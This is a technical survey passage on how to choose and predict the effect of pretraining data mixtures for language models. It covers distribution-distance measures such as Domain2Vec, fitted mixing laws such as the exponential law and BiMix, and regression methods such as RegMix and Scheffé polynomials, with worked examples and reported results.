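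Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analysed the classifier two-sample test in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The test checks whether a classifier can tell two datasets apart. It uses equal numbers of examples from each dataset, labelled by origin, and trains a classifier on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. With 400 test examples, an accuracy from about 45% to 55% is consistent with chance.

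These measures have predicted performance well in some settings. Xie and colleagues continued training a language model on data chosen by eight selection methods. Each method's reduction in KL divergence, relative to random selection, had a correlation of 0.82 with average accuracy on later tasks. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni continued training BERT, an older language model, on seven small collections of text and tested it on nine classification tasks. The rank correlation between n-gram coverage and improvement was between 0.55 and 0.76, depending on how they measured improvement.

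### Domain2Vec: matching mixtures without training

*Domain2Vec* describes every dataset in terms of 260 reference categories, called meta-domains. Its authors collected more than a billion documents and clustered the English and Chinese texts by their embeddings, which gave 120 meta-domains for each language. The other 20 are programming languages. The authors then trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a document belongs to each meta-domain. Averaging these probabilities over 1,000 documents from a dataset gives the dataset's domain vector, a list of 260 shares that sum to one.

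The vector of a mixture is the weighted average of its datasets' vectors. If $V$ is the table whose columns are those vectors and $v_{\text{val}}$ is the vector of the validation set, the method chooses the mixture

$$h^* = \arg\min_h \mathrm{Dist}(V h,\; v_{\text{val}})$$

For example, with two meta-domains, two datasets with the vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) match a validation vector of (0.65, 0.35) exactly when the first makes up 75% of the mixture. The method measures distance with the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small differences and linearly for large ones. A transport distance would also need a penalty for moving between each pair of meta-domains, and estimating 260 × 260 penalties would take further training runs.

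The test used six mixtures of C4 (a web collection) and Knowledge Pile (a collection of educational and technical text). For each of 20 validation sets, the method had to rank the mixtures by loss. The rank correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.35 for a simpler method based on embeddings. With other distances between the same vectors, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. If the authors chose the Huber loss because of this comparison, 0.67 slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

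A second variant uses training runs to learn how domain vectors relate to loss. The authors trained 10,500 small language models on different mixtures and recorded each model's loss on every meta-domain. For each meta-domain $i$, they fitted an ensemble of decision trees, $f_i$, that predicts the loss from the mixture's vector. The prediction for a validation set with shares $q_i$ is then

$$\hat L(h) = \sum_i q_i\, f_i(Vh)$$

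The rank correlation exceeded 0.9 on mixtures held out from fitting, while on the mixtures of C4 and Knowledge Pile it was only 0.46, lower than for matching without any training. The higher figure comes from predicting losses on the meta-domains themselves. The lower one also depends on how well 260 shares describe unfamiliar datasets. But developers can reuse the fitted functions when they add a dataset, because they can compute its vector from a sample of 1,000 documents without any new runs.

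Both variants also chose mixtures of 17 parts of The Pile, a large text collection, to lower the loss on its web component, Pile-CC. For models of up to 1 billion parameters, matching lowered this loss by about 4% compared with The Pile's original proportions, and the fitted variant lowered it by 4.6%. A perfect match would consist entirely of Pile-CC, but the matching method's mixture for the largest model contained only 38%, probably because the search drew random candidates around the natural proportions and averaged the best 100. *Domain2Vec* reports using 0.26% of the compute required by DoReMi, an earlier method with a 280-million-parameter proxy. That figure is the same for both variants, so it apparently leaves out the 10,500 small models.

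### When the measures disagree

Developers who need a model for a specialised field often pretrain it on general text and then fine-tune it on a small specialised dataset. In 2026, researchers tested whether mixing some of the specialised data into pretraining would give a better final model. They defined the benefit as the percentage reduction in loss on held-out specialised text after fine-tuning. If similarity determines the benefit, the benefit should be largest when the general text is least like the specialised text.

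A controlled test supported this. The researchers pretrained models with 160 million parameters on English and Japanese web text, using English–Japanese translations as the specialised data. As they reduced the Japanese share of the web text from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit rose from about 2% to 5%. The benefit had a correlation above 0.85 in absolute value with each of the five measures they tested: Jensen-Shannon divergence for one-, two- and three-token n-grams, MAUVE, and the classifier test.

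The agreement disappeared when the researchers compared different fields using models with 1 billion parameters. The benefit was 2.0% for music notation, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Its correlation with Jensen-Shannon divergence was between 0.32 and 0.57, and its correlation with MAUVE was −0.23, which has the expected sign but is weak. Its correlation with the classifier test was −0.98, compared with +0.90 in the Japanese experiment. The classifier was least accurate at distinguishing music from web text, although music benefited most.

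The researchers suspect that the embeddings picked up superficial features that music notation shares with web text, such as ordinary characters in structured patterns. The classifier's AUC, the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one from each source, was also close to the maximum of 1. Even for music it was 0.988, so the order of the three fields depended on tiny differences.

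The loss of an ordinarily pretrained model after fine-tuning on the specialised data was the only predictor that ranked all three fields correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three fields can be ordered in only six ways and a random guess would be right one time in six. The same loss also appears in the formula for the benefit, which makes some agreement likely. Measuring it also requires a trained model, which a distance is supposed to make unnecessary.

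The controlled test was easier because only the share of Japanese changed. Any measure that moves steadily with that share will correlate with the benefit. Fields differ in vocabulary, format and difficulty, and each measure weights these differently.

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) found a similar contrast in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. When they translated a task from English into other languages, a model trained mostly on English did worse on the versions with a higher KL divergence from its training data. But across the different tasks of a standard benchmark, the similarity measures did not correlate significantly with accuracy or with one another.

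### Equal distances, unequal errors

Distance can fail even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose the correct answer for input $x$ is $y = \max(0, x)$, and all the validation data lie at $x = 0$, where the answer is 0. Source A's data lie at $x = 1$ with label 1, and source B's data lie at $x = -1$ with label 0. Both sources are at distance 1 from the validation data.

A nearest-neighbour learner gives each new input the label of the closest training example. After training on A, it predicts 1 at $x = 0$, an error of 1, but after training on B it correctly predicts 0. No measure based only on the inputs can reveal this difference. The KL divergence from the validation data is infinite for both sources, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 bit for both, and a classifier can separate either source perfectly from the validation data.

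A cost that includes the labels, such as $|x - x'| + |y - y'|$, separates the two sources. Source A is now at a distance of 2, while B remains at 1. If A's share of a mixture is $p$, the transport distance is $1 + p$. The expected error is $p$ if the learner picks at random among equally close examples, so subtracting 1 from the distance gives the expected error.

This success depends on the learner. A learner that fits a straight line to a mixture of A and B predicts 0.5 at $x = 0$, regardless of their proportions. A learner restricted to multiples of $\max(0, x)$ makes no error with either source. The data and the distances are the same in all these cases, so even a distance that includes labels cannot predict the error without information about the model.

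### What a distance leaves out

A task's difficulty can vary even when the text stays the same. Yauney and colleagues gave a model posts from two online forums, one about bicycles and one about theoretical computer science. The model easily identified which forum a post came from, but its accuracy fell to chance when it had to predict whether the post was made before or after noon. The similarity to the training data was nearly the same for both tasks. This matters less when a developer compares mixtures on one validation set, because the task is the same for every mixture. But training sources also differ in how easily a model can learn from them.

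These measures cannot detect some kinds of noise. Shuffling the words of every validation document would produce a source with the same single-word frequencies as the validation set, so its KL divergence would be zero, but a language model could learn little about word order from it. False statements are harder to detect, because changing one number in a sentence leaves nearly all its n-grams intact and may barely change its embedding.

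These measures also do not reward diversity. Copying every document in a source ten times does not change its distance from the validation set, even though the copies add no information. *DataProphet* (2026) tested how well simple scores predict which datasets most improve models that handle both images and text. Agreement with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.274 for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the data. Multiplying perplexity by similarity raised agreement to 0.658. The researchers still considered this unsatisfactory, so they added diversity as a third component.

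Adding a data source can also harm a model. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, used records from 12 hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Adding one hospital's records to another's training data raised the AUC by 0.08 in one case and lowered it by 0.01 in another. Shen and colleagues measured the distance between hospitals with a classifier trained to tell their patients apart. For one hospital, adding the three closest hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three farthest lowered it to 0.826, despite the larger dataset.

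Across all pairs of hospitals, the relation was much weaker. The distance had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital made predictions for another, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Unlike in the example with A and B, including the labels in the distance made almost no difference, probably because a single yes-or-no outcome had little influence on a distance computed from many medical measurements.

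Whether a source helps also depends on how much data the developer already has, even when the distance between the source and the target stays the same. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the average of a measurement with a variance of 1, and a second hospital's true average is 0.4 higher. With 10 patients of its own, the first hospital's expected squared error is 0.1. Adding 10 patients from the second hospital reduces the error to 0.09, because the larger sample lowers the variance of the estimate to 0.05 and the bias adds only 0.04. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, pooling raises the error from 0.001 to 0.0405, because the bias still adds 0.04.

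In this example, distant data become less useful as the dataset grows, but the opposite can also happen, and a fixed distance cannot reflect either change. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by similarity to benchmark questions and tested how strictly to filter them. Keeping the closest 3% worked best at a training budget of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, but keeping the closest 30% worked best at $10^{23}$. Larger models benefited from more varied data even when the narrower selection had enough documents to train them without repetition.

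### Distances as a coarse screen

Distances are easiest to justify when no training is possible and the candidates differ greatly. In the filtering study, choosing documents similar to the benchmarks gave the same performance as a strong existing filter with less than half the compute. Xie and colleagues found that matching training data to the wrong task could hurt performance, with the worst choice among their selected datasets for each task lowering the score by 6% on average. In the hospital experiment, the closest sources also gave better results than the farthest ones. A buyer who has only samples from many sellers can reasonably use a distance to rule out the least relevant data.

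Choosing among the remaining candidates is harder. The training-free matching method has a rank correlation of 0.67, which means it orders about three in four pairs of mixtures correctly if predicted and true losses roughly follow a normal distribution. Mistakes are most likely between mixtures with similar losses, which are often the ones a developer still has to choose between.

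## Formulas that map mixture shares to loss at a fixed scale

A mixing law is an explicit formula for loss as a function of the mixture shares. Researchers fit it to training runs, so it can reflect effects that a distance misses, but it also takes more compute than a distance. Its accuracy depends on whether the formula has the right shape and whether there are enough runs to fit it.

### Hashimoto's formula

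Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, derived an early formula from the theory of optimal experimental design, which deals with choosing the most informative measurements. The idea is easiest to see for a model that has to estimate several unknown quantities. If each example from domain $j$ carries $\lambda_{ij}$ units of information about quantity $i$, then $D$ examples carry $D\sum_j \lambda_{ij}h_j$ units. The expected squared error of an estimate is the reciprocal of the information behind it, and adding up the errors gives

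$$L(D,h) \approx D^{-\alpha} \sum_i \frac{1}{\sum_j \lambda_{ij} h_j}$$

In this simple case $\alpha$ is 1, and smaller values allow for models that learn more slowly from extra data. If two equally informative domains each inform the model about only one quantity, the sum is proportional to $1/h_1 + 1/h_2$. It is lowest when the shares are equal and infinite if either domain is missing.

Hashimoto's predictions had an $r^2$ of about 0.9 on two standard supervised tasks, even under substantial extrapolation. An $r^2$ of 1 means that the predictions explain all the variation in performance. On machine translation and question answering, the $r^2$ was about 0.83, while many other methods did worse than random guessing.

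The formula treats the amount of data and its composition as separate factors. If one mixture has a 10% lower loss than another at a thousand examples, it also has a 10% lower loss at a million. Kang and colleagues object that sources of different quality improve a model at different rates, so $\alpha$ should depend on the mixture.

In the earlier example, pooling two hospitals' data reduced the error when each contributed 10 patients but raised it when each contributed 1,000. Hashimoto's formula cannot describe this reversal because it implies that pooling multiplies the error by the same factor at both sizes.

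Kang and colleagues also found the formula hard to fit, because the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of domains. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, it had the lowest error of any estimator on the mixtures used for fitting (0.83 and 0.44 percentage points of accuracy). Its errors on new mixtures were more than three times as large, a typical sign of overfitting.

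### The exponential law

A formula for a single scale only has to account for composition, because size doesn't change. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed one for language models in *Data Mixing Laws*, starting with two domains. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and Pile-CC web pages, containing 25% to 75% code. Each training run used 30 billion tokens.

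For each domain, they subtracted a constant from the validation loss and plotted the logarithm of the remainder against the domain's share. The points fell on a straight line, which means the loss follows an exponential curve:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i\, e^{t_{ii} h_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the constant, $k_i$ sets the size of the part of the loss that the mixture can change, and $t_{ii}$ is negative because more data from a domain reduces the loss on it. If $t_{ii}$ is −2, each additional ten percentage points of data from the domain removes 18% of the remaining loss above $c_i$. Five data points are a weak test of a curve with three free parameters, but the pattern held for both domains, both model sizes and several stages of training.

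With more than two domains, the formula also has to account for how the rest of the mixture is divided. Ye and colleagues tested four formulas that extend the two-domain curve and treat all domains alike, using mixtures of GitHub, Pile-CC and a collection of books called Books3. With shares in steps of one-eighth, there are 45 possible mixtures. They excluded those that would have used up all the data in a domain and randomly split the remaining 32 into 24 for fitting and 8 for checking.

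The table shows the mean absolute error on the eight check mixtures. Ye and colleagues also report the error from always predicting the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses in the fitting runs, which they call a random guess.

| Formula for $L_i$ | Coefficients | GitHub | Books3 | Pile-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess (midpoint) | none | 0.876 | 0.133 | 0.105 |
| Separate exponentials: $c_i + \sum_j k_{ij}\,e^{t_{ij}h_j}$ | 7 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
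| Separate exponentials with one weight: $c_i + k_i\sum_j e^{t_{ij}h_j}$ | 5 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Exponential of a product: $c_i + k_i \exp(\prod_j t_{ij}h_j)$ | 5 | 0.218 | 0.047 | 0.095 |
| Exponential of a sum: $c_i + k_i \exp(\sum_j t_{ij}h_j)$ | 5 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

The exponential of a product does badly for an obvious reason. The product is zero whenever any domain is missing, so the formula predicts the same loss for all such mixtures. The exponential of a sum removes 93% to 96% of the error of the midpoint guess. Separate exponentials are slightly more accurate on two of the three domains, but Ye and colleagues chose the exponential of a sum because it needs fewer coefficients:

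$$L_i(h) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} h_j\Big)$$

This test involved only interpolation, since the check mixtures came from the same grid as the fitting mixtures. Ye and colleagues note that many formulas can interpolate reasonably well. The results therefore support the exponential law as a compact description, but they are weak evidence that loss depends on the shares in this way.

### What the coefficients mean

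Ye and colleagues interpret a negative $t_{ij}$ as a sign that training data from domain $j$ reduce the loss on domain $i$, and a positive one as a sign of conflict. When they fitted the law to five broad categories of The Pile, most domains had little effect on one another, but dialogue reduced the loss on internet text, and symbolic data (code and mathematics problems) increased the loss on prose.

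However, the sign of $t_{ij}$ has no meaning on its own because the shares sum to one. Adding 1 to every $t_{ij}$ for a given validation domain multiplies the exponential by $e$, and dividing $k_i$ by $e$ cancels the change. The same predictions can therefore come from coefficients that are all negative or all positive. The starting point or a penalty on large coefficients determines which version a fitting program returns. Only the differences between coefficients for the same validation domain are informative. If $t_{ij}$ is lower than $t_{il}$, moving some of the mixture from domain $l$ to domain $j$ reduces the loss on domain $i$.

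With seven training domains, the law has nine coefficients for each validation domain, but because of this redundancy only eight are independent, so fitting them requires runs on at least eight different mixtures.

Along any straight line through the simplex, the formula's exponent changes at a constant rate, so the predicted loss on a single domain only rises, only falls or stays the same. The lowest predicted loss is therefore always at a corner, where all the training data come from one domain. A balanced mixture can be optimal only when the validation data combine several domains whose predicted losses are lowest at different corners.

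### Finding the best mixture of two domains

If the make-up of the validation set is known, its loss is the weighted average of the domain losses. Suppose it contains equal parts of two domains, the first domain's share of the training data is $p$, and the fitted laws are

$$L_1 = 1.8 + 1.2\,e^{-2p}, \qquad L_2 = 2.0 + 0.8\,e^{-1.5(1-p)}$$

| Share of domain 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
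| Loss on domain 1 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.14 | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Loss on domain 2 | 2.18 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.80 |
| Average | 2.59 | 2.31 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.38 |

At the minimum, a small increase in $p$ reduces the first loss by as much as it raises the second. This gives $2.4\,e^{-2p} = 1.2\,e^{-1.5(1-p)}$, and taking logarithms gives $p = (1.5 + \ln 2)/3.5$, or about 0.63. When all the $k_i$ are positive, as here, the average is a convex function of the shares, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum.

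The best training mixture differs from the validation mixture because the model gains more from additional data in the first domain. The mixtures can differ even when the domains are equally hard. *Shift is Good* (2025) gives the example of a student with 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history, where the error on each part is one divided by the hours spent on it. Spending 90 hours on history gives an overall error rate of 2%. Spending 75 lowers it to 1.6%, because the 15 hours moved to the rest of the exam reduce the overall error more than they would if spent on history.

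The average loss in the table also changes very little near its minimum. Equal shares and a 75% share both give an average loss only 0.01 above the lowest value. A mixing law therefore has to be very accurate to improve on a reasonable guess, although a small error in the chosen share also raises the loss only slightly.

The two-domain law also applies to continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model further on new data. Too much new data can make the model worse at what it learned before. Ye and colleagues continued training a 70-million-parameter model for 10 billion tokens on four mixtures of Python code and The Pile, the model's original training data. They fitted the law to the results and solved it for the share of Python at which the loss on The Pile would stay the same. A model trained with that share performed about as well on The Pile as before and better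 on Python.

### Validation sets of unknown make-up

A validation set may consist of user requests that do not correspond to any training domain. Ye and colleagues handle this by assuming that it contains several hidden, or implicit, domains, each with its own exponential law. The loss on the whole set is then

$$L(h) = \sum_i s_i \Big[c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}h_j\Big)\Big]$$

where $s_i$ is the proportion of the validation set that belongs to implicit domain $i$. The fit estimates these proportions along with the other constants and needs only the overall loss from each run. Because the formula adds up several exponentials, it can also predict an optimum inside the simplex for a validation set that looks like a single domain.

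Ye and colleagues tested this on a validation set made from the five broad categories of The Pile. Assuming at least five implicit domains gave lower errors than fitting a law to each known category and combining the predictions. Errors stayed low with many more implicit domains than necessary, so the researchers used 30 in later experiments.

The fitted proportions $s_i$ do not show what the validation set contains, because different values can give the same predictions. Doubling $s_i$ and halving $k_i$ leaves the exponential term unchanged, and the constants $s_i c_i$ affect the loss only through their sum. Even after removing such redundancies, a law with 30 implicit domains and seven training domains has 211 independent coefficients. Ye and colleagues fitted a law of this size to only 20 mixtures. They combined many fits with boosting to keep the predictions stable. They also argue that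 fitting the law takes fewer runs than its size suggests, because most domains barely affect one another.

The accuracy of the fitted law also depends on which mixtures are used for the runs. Ye and colleagues generated candidate mixtures by starting from the largest available share of each domain and repeatedly halving it, which spreads the losses more evenly than equal steps would. They trained their smallest model on 40 of these mixtures and kept the group of 20 whose fitted law best predicted all 40. This is a reasonable way to plan runs that need more compute, but the selected group's error understates the error to expect from an ordinary group of 20. Their evidence that a few runs are enough is optimistic for the same reason, since they selected the batch with the lowest error for each number of runs.

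### BiMix: one domain at a time

The number of coefficients in the exponential law grows with the square of the number of domains. Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, proposed a formula in which the loss on a domain depends only on that domain's own share and the number of training steps $s$:

$$L_i = \frac{A_i}{h_i^{\alpha_i}}\left(\frac{B_i}{s^{\beta_i}} + C_i\right)$$

At a fixed number of steps, the term in brackets is constant and the formula becomes a power law with two coefficients per domain. If $\alpha_i$ is 0.1, doubling a domain's share reduces the loss on it by 6.7%, whatever the starting share. For the 22 domains of The Pile, the exponential law has 528 coefficients at a fixed scale and BiMix has 44. Each run gives a loss for every domain, and fitting takes at least 23 runs for the exponential law and at least two for BiMix.

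Ge and colleagues based the formula on models they trained on The Pile and on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection with seven domains. The models had the same architecture as DoReMi's 280-million-parameter proxy. When they plotted loss against a domain's share on logarithmic axes, the points were close to a straight line, as a power law requires. On unseen mixtures, $R^2$ was above 0.97. The candidate mixtures for fitting were the data's original proportions, the proportions DoReMi chose, and some based on the entropy (unpredictability) of the text. They were not designed to keep one domain's share constant while varying the others.

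BiMix ignores that kind of variation. If a mixture contains 20% code and a developer replaces its novels with discussions from a programming forum, BiMix predicts the same loss on code, even if the discussions lower that loss a great deal. The exponential law can learn this effect if the fitting runs vary the two sources separately. BiMix also cannot predict the loss on validation data that match none of the training domains, because such data have no share in the mixture.

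### When a share approaches zero

Under a power law, the predicted loss on a domain goes to infinity as that domain's share of the training data goes to zero. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws because real losses stay moderate when a domain is missing, in their experience no higher than about 10. For example, a model that has never seen legal text can still predict much of it from what it learned about English in other domains.

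The predicted loss can still be sensible when a share is very small but positive. With $L = 2h^{-0.1}$, it is 3.2 at a share of 1% and 5.0 at a share of 0.01%. But the formula is undefined at zero. In their comparison of mixing laws on 17 domains of The Pile, Dai and Zheng excluded observations with a zero share when a formula would have required dividing by zero, so the errors they report may not all be based on the same observations.

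The exponential law predicts a finite loss at zero share, but it may underestimate the value of the first data from a domain. In the earlier two-domain example, the first percentage point of domain 1 reduces the loss on that domain by 0.024, and the second reduces it by 0.023. Under the power law above, going from 1% to 2% reduces the loss by 0.21, about 50 times as much as going from 51% to 52%. The two curves can look alike between 25% and 75%, where Ye and colleagues ran their first experiment, and still differ greatly at small shares. With 17 domains the average share is only 6%, so the behaviour near zero affects most of the mixture.

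A search that uses BiMix always selects some data from every domain in the validation set, because BiMix predicts infinite loss if one is left out. With the exponential law, the search can drop a domain entirely. To choose between the two results, a developer needs fitting runs where the domain's share is very small and others where it is zero.

### Competition for a model's capacity

Both formulas are descriptions of observed curves. Dai and Zheng tried to explain the curves with a model of what a network learns. They assume that all domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each also has its own rare skills, whose frequency falls according to a power law. A network has room for a limited number of skills, $N$, and learns those that reduce its training loss most. If it learns the $x_i$ most frequent skills of domain $i$, training amounts to choosing the $x_i$ that minimise

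$$\sum_i h_i c_i x_i^{-b_i}$$

within the available capacity. The constants $c_i$ and $b_i$ describe how costly the missing skills are and how quickly they become rare.

In this model, the loss on a domain can change while its own share stays the same. If the domains are equal with $b_i = 1$ and we ignore the common skills, the best $x_i$ is proportional to the square root of $h_i$. When domain 1 has half the mixture and one other domain has the rest, domain 1 gets half the capacity. When two other domains split the rest equally, domain 1 gets only 41% of the capacity and the reducible part of its loss is 21% higher, whereas BiMix would predict no change.

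Competition for capacity cannot fully explain how the mixture affects loss, because on its own it would make the best training mixture identical to the validation mixture. Dai and Zheng therefore add a term, $A_i(Dh_i)^{-a_i}$, for the noise that remains when a network has trained on too few examples of a skill. This term shifts the best mixture towards domains that are harder to learn.

On the 17 domains, the version with only competition had a mean relative error of 2.1%, and adding the noise term reduced it to 1.5%. The additive formula of Shukor and colleagues had an error of 2.2%, but it has 35 coefficients per domain, compared with three and five for the two versions. Dai and Zheng also trained models on the mixtures that the formulas recommended, and the mixture from their full formula gave the best result in all four settings.

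Dai and Zheng's model has no term for rare skills in one domain that can also be learned from another domain's data, as rare coding skills might be learned from a programming forum. They argue that these shared skills would change the loss relatively little when the mixture changes. In a test with artificial data, their formula stayed accurate when up to 40% of the rare skills were shared.

The comparison also reflects differences in how the formulas were fitted. Dai and Zheng fitted the exponential law, which had the highest relative error, with a standard curve-fitting routine started from several random points. They fitted their own formula with a search method better suited to escaping poor local solutions. Ye and colleagues had used boosting for the exponential law, so part of the law's error may come from how Dai and Zheng estimated its coefficients.

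### Good formulas with poor coefficients

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined whether methods for choosing mixtures fail because they assume the wrong formula or because they get its coefficients wrong. They trained 160-million-parameter models on six combinations of two, three or seven SlimPajama domains. The exponential law fitted the full-length runs with an average $R^2$ of 0.991 and a mean squared error of 0.00089, or a typical error of about 0.03. They call the law log-linear because the logarithm of the loss above $c_i$ is a linear function of the shares.

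Chen and colleagues conclude that the formula is sound and that poor mixtures are largely due to inaccurate coefficients. The direct evidence comes from three methods that adjust the mixture during training, using a simpler linear law. The closer a method's coefficients were to the best-fitting ones, the more it tended to improve on equal shares, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. They did not run this test on the exponential law because they reasoned that its coefficients come from full runs and so differ from the best ones only through estimation error.

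That estimation error can still be large, as their comparison with equal shares shows. Equal shares, which they call stratified sampling, require no experiments. The exponential law and a grid search, which picks the best mixture it has tried, could each use ten full-length runs. The table gives the change in average test perplexity relative to equal shares. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

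| Domains | Equal shares (perplexity) | Exponential law | Best mixture tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| GitHub, C4 | 36.0 | −0.11 | −0.41 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.64 | −0.65 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.60 | −0.25 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +0.24 | +0.30 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +1.64 | +0.49 |

The exponential law beat equal shares in four of the six cases, by 0.3% to 1.7%. These gains are about as small as the flat minimum in the two-domain example would suggest. Its worst result came with all seven domains, where it did 6.2% worse than equal shares. In four cases, it also did worse than the best of the ten mixtures already tried, so fitting the formula gave the developer no improvement over the existing runs.

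The poor result with seven domains is consistent with the diagnosis of bad coefficients, because the law then has eight independent coefficients for each loss and ten runs leave little room to average out noise. Chen and colleagues used 40 runs to show that the law fits well with seven domains, so that fit does not guarantee a good choice of mixture from ten runs. They expect the law to choose better mixtures with a larger budget. Their runs were also short, with about 82 million tokens for two or three domains and 655 million for seven, compared with 30 billion in the experiments of Ye and colleagues.

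The results were much worse with less computation. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten runs, each a twentieth of the full length, then used the resulting mixtures for full runs. The exponential law now beat equal shares in only two of the six cases. With seven domains, training on its mixture gave a perplexity of 37.7, compared with 26.4 for equal shares and 27.7 for the mixture that did best in the short runs.

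## Black-box regression on many small training runs

Black-box regression predicts validation loss from each data source's share of the training mixture, without assuming a particular formula. It can represent more complicated relationships than a mixing law, but it usually needs more training runs.

### RegMix

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, drawn from 17 domains of The Pile. They recorded each model's loss on Pile-CC, the web component. They estimated that the 512 runs together took about 2% of the computation of one run with 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens.

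Liu and colleagues drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the simplex. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_i$ per domain, and its density at a mixture $h$ is proportional to $\prod_i h_i^{\alpha_i - 1}$. If $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, the average share of domain $i$ is $\alpha_i/\alpha_0$. A small $\alpha_0$ produces mixtures in which a few domains take up nearly everything, and a large one produces mixtures close to the average. They set the averages to the natural proportions of the data and varied $\alpha_0$ from 0.1 to 5. For a domain with 14% of the data, the standard deviation of its share is then 33 percentage points at $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ and 14 at $\alpha_0 = 5$.

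They compared two regressors, a linear formula with a penalty on large coefficients and LightGBM, which builds an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree divides the space of possible mixtures with tests such as whether the share of web text exceeds 40%, and predicts a constant for each region. LightGBM adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. The ensemble can therefore represent thresholds and interactions between domains, which a linear formula cannot.

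In its last step, RegMix predicts the loss of a million random mixtures, which takes less than ten seconds of processor time, and averages the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. The result was 87% Pile-CC, 6% chat logs, 2% medical abstracts, just under 2% Wikipedia and traces of other domains. A 1-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on this mixture had a lower loss on Pile-CC than models trained on 64 other mixtures.

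On new mixtures, LightGBM's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the losses of the small models and 0.97 with those of the 1-billion-parameter models. The linear formula's correlations were 0.90 and 0.88. LightGBM's mean squared error on the small models was 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 in the predicted loss. It ranked the mixtures accurately despite this error because random mixtures range from almost no web text to almost all web text, so their losses on web text differ widely.

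For a fixed amount of computation, using more runs improved predictions more than using longer runs. Fitting to 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than fitting to 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

In the later Olmix study, Chen and colleagues found that RegMix used the same mixtures to decide when to stop adding trees and to report accuracy, which makes LightGBM look more accurate than it is. They also found that the "1M" models in the public code have closer to 15 million parameters. This may be because Liu and colleagues don't count embedding parameters, which store a vector for each token. Embeddings account for about 13 million of the parameters in Olmix's own 15-million-parameter proxy. The difference matters to anyone copying the method because proxies with only 1 million parameters in total were much less reliable in the Olmix tests.

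*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) objects that RegMix overfits the validation distribution by choosing so much web text and so little Wikipedia. Its proposed method chose 59% Pile-CC and 31% Wikipedia, and the resulting model had an average task score of 48.50, only slightly above RegMix's 48.22. A regression that predicts loss on web text can be expected to favour web text, so the objection is mainly to the choice of validation set.

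### Scheffé polynomials

Statisticians have long studied mixture experiments, in which a result such as the taste of a food depends on the proportions of its ingredients. Their standard tools are Scheffé polynomials, which date from 1958. The first-order version is $\sum_i \beta_i h_i$. It needs no separate constant, because the shares sum to one and a constant can be added to every $\beta_i$ instead. The second-order version adds a term for each pair of domains:

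$$L(h) = \sum_i \beta_i h_i + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} h_i h_j$$

Squared shares are unnecessary, since $h_i^2$ equals $h_i$ minus the products of $h_i$ with every other share.

With two domains, three runs determine the formula. Suppose the loss is 3.0 after training on domain 1 alone, 2.8 on domain 2 alone and 2.6 on equal parts. The first two runs give $\beta_1 = 3.0$ and $\beta_2 = 2.8$. Without an interaction, equal parts would give 2.9, so $\beta_{12}/4 = -0.3$ and $\beta_{12} = -1.2$. The predicted loss is lowest, at 2.59, when domain 1 has a share of 42%, whereas the first-order formula would put the minimum at domain 2 alone.

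With 17 domains, the second-order formula has 153 coefficients. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) fitted it to RegMix's 512 runs with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. This left 80 coefficients, 17 for single domains and 63 for pairs of domains. The paper then compared the predicted and observed rankings of new mixtures at three model sizes. The table gives the rank correlations with 95% intervals.

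| Regressor | 1M parameters (256 mixtures) | 60M parameters (256 mixtures) | 1B parameters (64 mixtures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé | 0.902 (0.869–0.925) | 0.892 (0.859–0.917) | 0.879 (0.767–0.942) |
| Second-order Scheffé | 0.937 (0.914–0.952) | 0.939 (0.916–0.954) | 0.975 (0.949–0.985) |
| LightGBM | 0.990 (0.986–0.992) | 0.986 (0.979–0.989) | 0.962 (0.913–0.982) |

LightGBM is clearly better at the two smaller sizes. At 1 billion parameters the second-order polynomial is slightly ahead, but the intervals overlap. Mao and Du caution that only 64 mixtures were available at that size, and they conclude that the two perform comparably. The intervals account for the choice of test mixtures but not for the choice of the 512 small runs used to fit the formulas, so a different set of runs could change the results further.

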